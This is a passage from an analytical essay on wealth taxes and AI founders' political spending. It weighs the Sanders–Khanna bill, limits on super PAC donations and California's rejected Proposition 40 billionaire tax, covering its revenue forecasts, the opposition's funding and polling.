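This is a large reduction, but it still leaves an average of $89 billion each. In the table, ten years of the 5% tax leave the founder with $19.0 billion, the same amount the one-time tax leaves on the first day. Even if the shares never rose again, the 5% tax would take about 44 years to bring the founder down to $1 billion, where the tax would stop. By Sanders and Khanna's figures, Elon Musk would owe $42 billion in the first year and have $792 billion left, more than 1,700 times his $445 million of midterm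 spending.

However, a tax that reduces what billionaires can afford to spend on politics would not necessarily reduce what they do spend. If they give a fixed fraction of their wealth, a tax that halves their wealth would also halve their giving, but no study establishes that they behave this way. Most AI billionaires give such a tiny fraction that other things, such as how much a new law might cost them, probably matter more. A tax could increase political spending, because a founder facing a bill of $1 billion a year has a strong reason to fund a campaign to repeal it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $100 million to the effort against California's tax, according to Rainey.

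Another reply is that the revenue would strengthen the government. Regulators are short of AI experts, and $1 billion a year from one founder would pay for 4,000 specialists at $250,000 each. This is a better argument than the one about shrinking fortunes, because it doesn't depend on billionaires running short of money. But Sanders and Khanna would spend the revenue mainly on direct payments, health care, housing, child care and teachers' pay. And $1 billion a year is a small enough part of federal spending that Congress could hire the specialists without a billionaire tax.

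The most promising reply is that shares can carry votes, and a public fund with enough votes could stop a company from giving money to super PACs. No tax on shareholders' wealth can do that. At Anthropic, the result would depend on the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. If the fund received only new ordinary shares, it could own half the company and still have just 25% of the votes, while the founders kept about 56%.

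Sanders's bill tries to avoid this by requiring companies to hand over shares in exact proportion to their existing equity. The fund might then claim half of the Class F votes too, which would cut the founders to about 31%. His summary doesn't explain how a company would divide a single share. The bill would also guarantee the fund seats on the board, a more dependable source of power at a company structured like Anthropic. The founders could still spend their own money on politics.

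### Limits on campaign money

Limits on political donations would be a more direct remedy. Federal law caps a person's gifts to a candidate at $3,500 per election in 2025–26 but sets no limit on gifts to super PACs. Four people gave Leading the Future $75 million, and all four could still have given that much under a wealth tax. If Congress had capped each donor at $5,000 per super PAC, a network with three super PACs could have collected at most $60,000 from them.

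The main obstacle is again the Constitution. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on independent spending, which it saw as protected speech and less likely to corrupt. After *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to such groups in 2024, and a federal judge blocked it in 2025.

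The Supreme Court has not itself decided whether governments may cap donations to super PACs, so a cap might survive. But under *Buckley* a billionaire could still buy adverts personally. Stopping that would take a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

Disclosure rules are on much firmer legal ground. Congress could require dark money groups to name their large donors, which might matter a good deal now that AI money has become a liability with voters. It could also match small donations with public funds, as New York City does, so that candidates depend less on the rich. Matching funds would help a legislator survive an $8 million attack, though they would not reduce what a founder can spend.

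None of these measures would stop wealthy founders from hiring lobbyists, funding research institutes or buying media companies. A tax large enough to shrink fortunes would slightly weaken all these activities, while a cap on donations would sharply restrict one. The cap would have made far more difference in the elections the November campaigners had just watched.

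## California's vote on a billionaire tax, and the polls

On 3 November 2026, 16 days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% of the net worth of the state's billionaires. The vote was the nearest thing to a real test of the campaigners' demand. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026).

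The measure was meant to pay for health care, and any limit on billionaires' power would have been a side effect. Ninety per cent of the money would have gone to health services and the rest to education and food assistance, mainly to make up for federal cuts that Congress passed in 2025. The union behind the measure estimated that the state would lose $100 billion in federal health funding over five years.

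### How the tax would have worked

The tax applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and covered what they owned worldwide on 31 December 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*. The early residence date was meant to stop billionaires from escaping the tax by moving during the campaign. Anthropic's listing would have counted because wealth was valued at the end of the year. At the offer price, a founder with 240 million shares would have owed about $1 billion, and all seven founders together about $7 billion, assuming they lived in the state on 1 January.

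The rate rose gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, so someone worth $1.02 billion would have paid 1%. This avoided the sudden jump in Sanders and Khanna's federal bill. Property that billionaires owned directly was exempt, as were most pensions. A promise to give money to charity reduced the tax only if the charity could legally enforce it and the donor had made it by 15 October 2025, so the Anthropic founders' 80% pledge would probably not have lowered their tax.

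Boll and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of California billionaires' wealth consists of unrealised gains. On that basis, the tax was equivalent to a one-time 6.25% charge on those gains, less than half the state's top income tax rate of 13.3%.

Billionaires could have paid in 2027 or in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. On a $1 billion bill, the charges would have totalled about $150 million. People whose bill was larger than all their listed investments could have postponed the excess and paid 5% of whatever they later took out of their other assets. The option to postpone would have helped insiders at private companies such as OpenAI, but Anthropic's founders would have lost it when their company listed.

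### Shares with extra votes

Technology founders feared that the state would tax them based on their voting power. For business interests without a market price, the measure presumed that a person's ownership share was at least as large as their share of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together own about 11.3% of Alphabet but control 52.3% of its votes, according to the Tax Foundation. A tax based on their votes would have been more than four times as large as one based on their ownership, and would have taken about 23% of the value of their shares.

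The measure's drafters called this a misreading in a memo summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares* (2026). The measure required the state to value publicly traded assets at their market price. For other assets, a taxpayer with clear evidence that the presumed value was too high could submit an appraisal instead.

Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, replied that founders' special shares do not trade on any exchange, even when the company's ordinary shares do. Appraisers might also hesitate to certify a lower value, because the measure let the state fine them if it disagreed. But he accepted that the authors had not intended this result and that the tax authority might well avoid it.

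Anthropic would have been an awkward case because its founders' voting majority depends on the Class F share, which has no market price. Each founder has about 9% of the votes but less than 2% of the stock. On the harshest reading, each would have owed nearly $5 billion at the offer price instead of $1 billion. An appraisal would probably have reduced that amount, but a founder could reasonably have worried about relying on one.

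### Why the revenue forecasts differed

Four professors who helped design the tax defended it in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* (Galle, Gamage and colleagues). They forecast about $100 billion in revenue by taking Forbes's figure for the wealth of California's billionaires, multiplying it by 5%, and subtracting 10% for all forms of avoidance. Boll and colleagues updated the forecast to $104 billion in July.

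Economists at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford University, expected the tax to raise about $40 billion. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* sets out their calculation. Excluding residential property and people who had left long before, chiefly Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, gave a forecast of $94.2 billion. Removing six billionaires who had publicly announced their departure before 1 January lowered it to $67.5 billion. The economists then used European studies of wealth taxes to allow for people who had left quietly, which lowered it to $40 billion. They later cut the forecast to about $30 billion.

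| Forecast | Revenue | Who escapes the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104 billion | 10% of the tax base, through avoidance of all kinds |
| Boll and colleagues, more departures | $89 billion | Page and three others as well |
| Liberty Lens, announced departures | $67.5 billion | six people who said they had left |
| Liberty Lens, final step | $40 billion | many others who left without saying so |

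The first disagreement is mainly about whether Page and Brin left California in time to avoid the tax. They hold almost a quarter of all California billionaires' wealth, so the six announced departures could hardly have removed nearly 30% of the tax base without them. Boll and colleagues accept that Page may have left in time, since he was reportedly living mostly in Florida by then. They doubt that Brin had, because he still worked at Google in Silicon Valley and split his time between California and Nevada. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million*, Brin's bill could have reached $13 billion. If he too had escaped the tax, the $89 billion would have fallen to roughly $77 billion.

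That would have left a modest gap between the two sides, mostly because they used different dates and definitions. The step from $67.5 billion to $40 billion is harder to justify. The European studies measured responses to taxes people could still avoid by moving, whereas this measure fixed residence only weeks after its final text appeared. To reach $40 billion, a great many billionaires would have had to leave California almost immediately and unnoticed. However, a court might have struck down the early residence date, and later departures would then have counted too.

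In *Proposition 40* (2026), the state's Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. It did not choose between the forecasts. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* also traced the gap between them mainly to assumptions about who had given up California residence.

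### Could the tax have lost money?

The Hoover economists also argued that the tax would leave the state $24.7 billion worse off on average across their simulations. They assumed that billionaires who left would never return, so the state would lose their income tax permanently. Boll and colleagues objected that this assumption produced the result. At the 1.5% discount rate they attribute to the Hoover team, losing $1 billion a year is equivalent to losing $67 billion today if the loss is permanent, but less than $5 billion if it lasts five years.

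Boll and colleagues think most departures would have been temporary, since a one-time tax gives nobody a reason to stay away permanently. They estimate that all of California's billionaires together pay only about $3.2 billion a year in income tax. They calculate that even if a quarter of the billionaires left, it would take 100 years for the lost income tax to equal the revenue from the wealth tax.

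The Hoover economists replied that nobody should have believed the tax would be levied only once. The measure would have removed a limit in the state constitution on taxing financial assets, and they pointed out that California had extended a "temporary" 2012 income tax on high earners. Their argument is good, because voters made that income tax permanent on the same day they rejected Proposition 40, and the union had promised another wealth tax if the first one failed.

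But the argument also undermines Hoover's estimate of a $24.7 billion loss, which counted the revenue from only one wealth tax. If billionaires stayed away because they expected more such taxes, the estimate should also have included the revenue those taxes would raise from everyone who remained.

Walczak estimated a larger loss of income tax, $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion a year, according to CalTax's *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure's Drafting Errors*. That is more income tax than Boll and colleagues think all the state's billionaires pay. They say he overestimated the tax on the company shares of Page, Brin and Mark Zuckerberg roughly sixfold, by assuming that the three had as much taxable income relative to their wealth as other billionaires do.

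### The campaign

The measure came from SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union led by Dave Regan. According to The Information, Regan consulted other union leaders around the time he filed the proposal, and some wanted him to drop it because they feared it would get in the way of other taxes on wealth. At least one big teachers' union was frustrated by how little money the measure offered education. The New Republic's *Deep Inside the Chaotic Politics of the California Billionaire Tax* reports that the professors had at first seemed likely to work with the California Teachers Association, which later opposed the measure.

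Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, tried to keep the tax off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, but his office said the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for the tax. Both main candidates for governor opposed it, as did the state's associations of doctors and school boards and the California affiliates of Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care.

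These groups' own reasons were that the revenue would have lasted a few years, while the federal cuts had no end date, and that the measure was exempt from a rule that reserves part of the state's tax revenue for schools.

Other claims against the tax were misleading. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40*, opponents warned that it would tax retirement accounts for the first time. The measure exempted most of these accounts. It taxed only billionaires, and only on holdings above $10 million in one type of account. Opponents also stated as fact that the tax would cost California $25 billion, although this was the average of simulations in which 29% of outcomes were positive. Supporters promised about $100 billion without mentioning any doubt.

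### Who paid for the opposition

Hwang reported that billionaires spent $378 million against the tax, more than ten times what supporters spent. The $378 million is about twice what the AI industry gave to political groups ahead of the midterms, but less than 0.4% of what the authors expected the tax to raise.

The spending gap between the two sides widened late in the campaign. Stan (2026), in *Tech billionaires spend $120M against California tax*, reported that by early July the opponents had contributed about $120 million and were outspending the union four to one. Poston (2026), in *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort*, reported that their total had reached $304 million by 30 October and that the fight over the measure accounted for nearly half of all spending on California's ballot measures.

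Most of the money went through a committee called Building a Better California, which raised more than $333 million. Brin gave nearly a third of it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Other donors to the opposition included Page, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Peter Thiel.

None of these four founded Anthropic or OpenAI. People at those companies may have made smaller gifts, but the best-documented money came from donors tied to Google, which listed in 2004. Google is one of the largest AI developers and a major shareholder in Anthropic, so these donors were AI insiders in a broad sense, but a recent listing had not enriched them.

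Brin's $102 million donation made sense on purely financial grounds. He faced a possible tax bill of $13 billion, so the donation would pay for itself if it lowered the measure's chance of passing by about 0.8 percentage points. He would have kept the whole saving, unlike an executive whose donations mainly benefit the company, and this helps explain why he gave so much.

His committee also spent money on other causes. In *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure*, Hong (2026) expected the organisation to outlast the fight over the tax.

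### The other measures on the ballot

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. The legislature cannot override it, so the union's plan for a new wealth tax in 2028 would first require voters to undo the ban. Newsom endorsed Proposition 42, and Brin's committee paid to promote it. The ban does not affect federal taxes.

Proposition 42 gave the tax's opponents another way to stop it. If it or another rival measure, Proposition 41, had received more votes than Proposition 40, the courts could have blocked the tax even if a majority had supported it.

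But Californians did approve Proposition 3, which made permanent the higher income tax rates on individuals earning more than about $371,000 a year. The revenue pays for education. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for people with higher incomes.

### Did money defeat the tax?

The result appears to fit the November warning well. A few very rich people faced a tax on their wealth, spent hundreds of millions of dollars opposing it and won. The union said that "buying an election is not the same as winning the debate". The spending could have changed the result, because the measure would have passed if about 3% of voters had switched sides.

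The timing also fits. *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) reports that polls favoured the tax earlier in the year and turned against it before the election. The opponents' spending more than tripled between July and November. Advertising may also be more persuasive here than in elections for office, because a ballot measure has no party label to guide voters.

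Support for ballot measures often falls as voters hear the case against them, though, and a similar tax lost in 2022 without such lopsided spending. That measure, Proposition 30, would have raised income tax on Californians earning over $2 million, mainly to pay for electric vehicles. Supporters, funded largely by the ride-hailing company Lyft, outspent opponents. Newsom appeared in adverts against it, and support among likely voters fell from 55% in September to 41% by late October in polls by the Public Policy Institute of California. The measure lost by 15 percentage points. Opposition from a popular Democratic governor may therefore explain much of the fall in support in 2026 as well.

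The rival explanation is that voters disliked this particular tax. They accepted higher taxes on large incomes the same day. Opponents could also point to real problems with Proposition 40, including its temporary revenue, its unclear rule on voting shares and the risk to the state budget if billionaires left.

The votes on income tax are weaker support for this explanation than they seem. Proposition 3 kept rates that people were already paying, and neither it nor the measures in Washington and Colorado faced opposition spending close to $378 million. These votes cannot show how Proposition 40 would have done in a campaign with less spending.

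The passage of Proposition 42, which bans all wealth taxes, is stronger evidence against the idea that voters objected only to the tax's design. Voters who wanted a better wealth tax had every reason to oppose the ban. Some may have found the competing measures confusing, and the same donors paid for both campaigns. But at least some of the majority seem to have objected to taxing wealth at all.

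The flaws in the tax's design and the billionaires' spending probably reinforced each other. The flaws gave Newsom, doctors and teachers respectable reasons to object, and the billionaires paid to publicize those objections to voters. It is impossible to tell from one election how much each contributed.

### What voters and pollsters were asked

In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted, support for the tax differed much more by age than by income. Most Californians under 30 voted for it, while roughly seven in ten aged 65 and over voted against it. About half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax, and nearly six in ten of those with higher incomes opposed it, ABC News reported. Only about 250 people would have paid the tax, so the many lower-income voters who opposed it must have had reasons other than their own tax bill. Robert Swonger, an auto glass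 technician near Sacramento, said he would like billionaires to have less money but doubted that "taxing them out of existence is going to work".

Wealth taxes have usually done better in national polls. In January 2020, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,441 American adults whether the very rich should "contribute an extra share of their total wealth each year" to support public programmes, and 64% agreed. That is 17 percentage points higher than the vote for Proposition 40, even though the country is less Democratic than California.

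The wording probably explains part of the difference. The Reuters/Ipsos question named a popular purpose and mentioned no drawbacks. California's official ballot title was "Imposes one-time tax on certain taxpayers", which mentions neither billionaires nor health care, although the summary of the fiscal effects did mention billionaires. Voters had also spent months hearing that the tax would drive wealthy people out of the state. The referendum therefore measured support for a specific tax after a campaign against it, rather than for the general idea of a wealth tax.

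Public anger at AI companies is also an unreliable guide to support for taxing their owners. Neither the local votes against data centres nor the Guardrails Action survey on AI donations measured opinion on what should happen to the profits from AI. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may also oppose new taxes, and the campaign for Proposition 40 was about funding hospitals rather than sharing the gains from AI.
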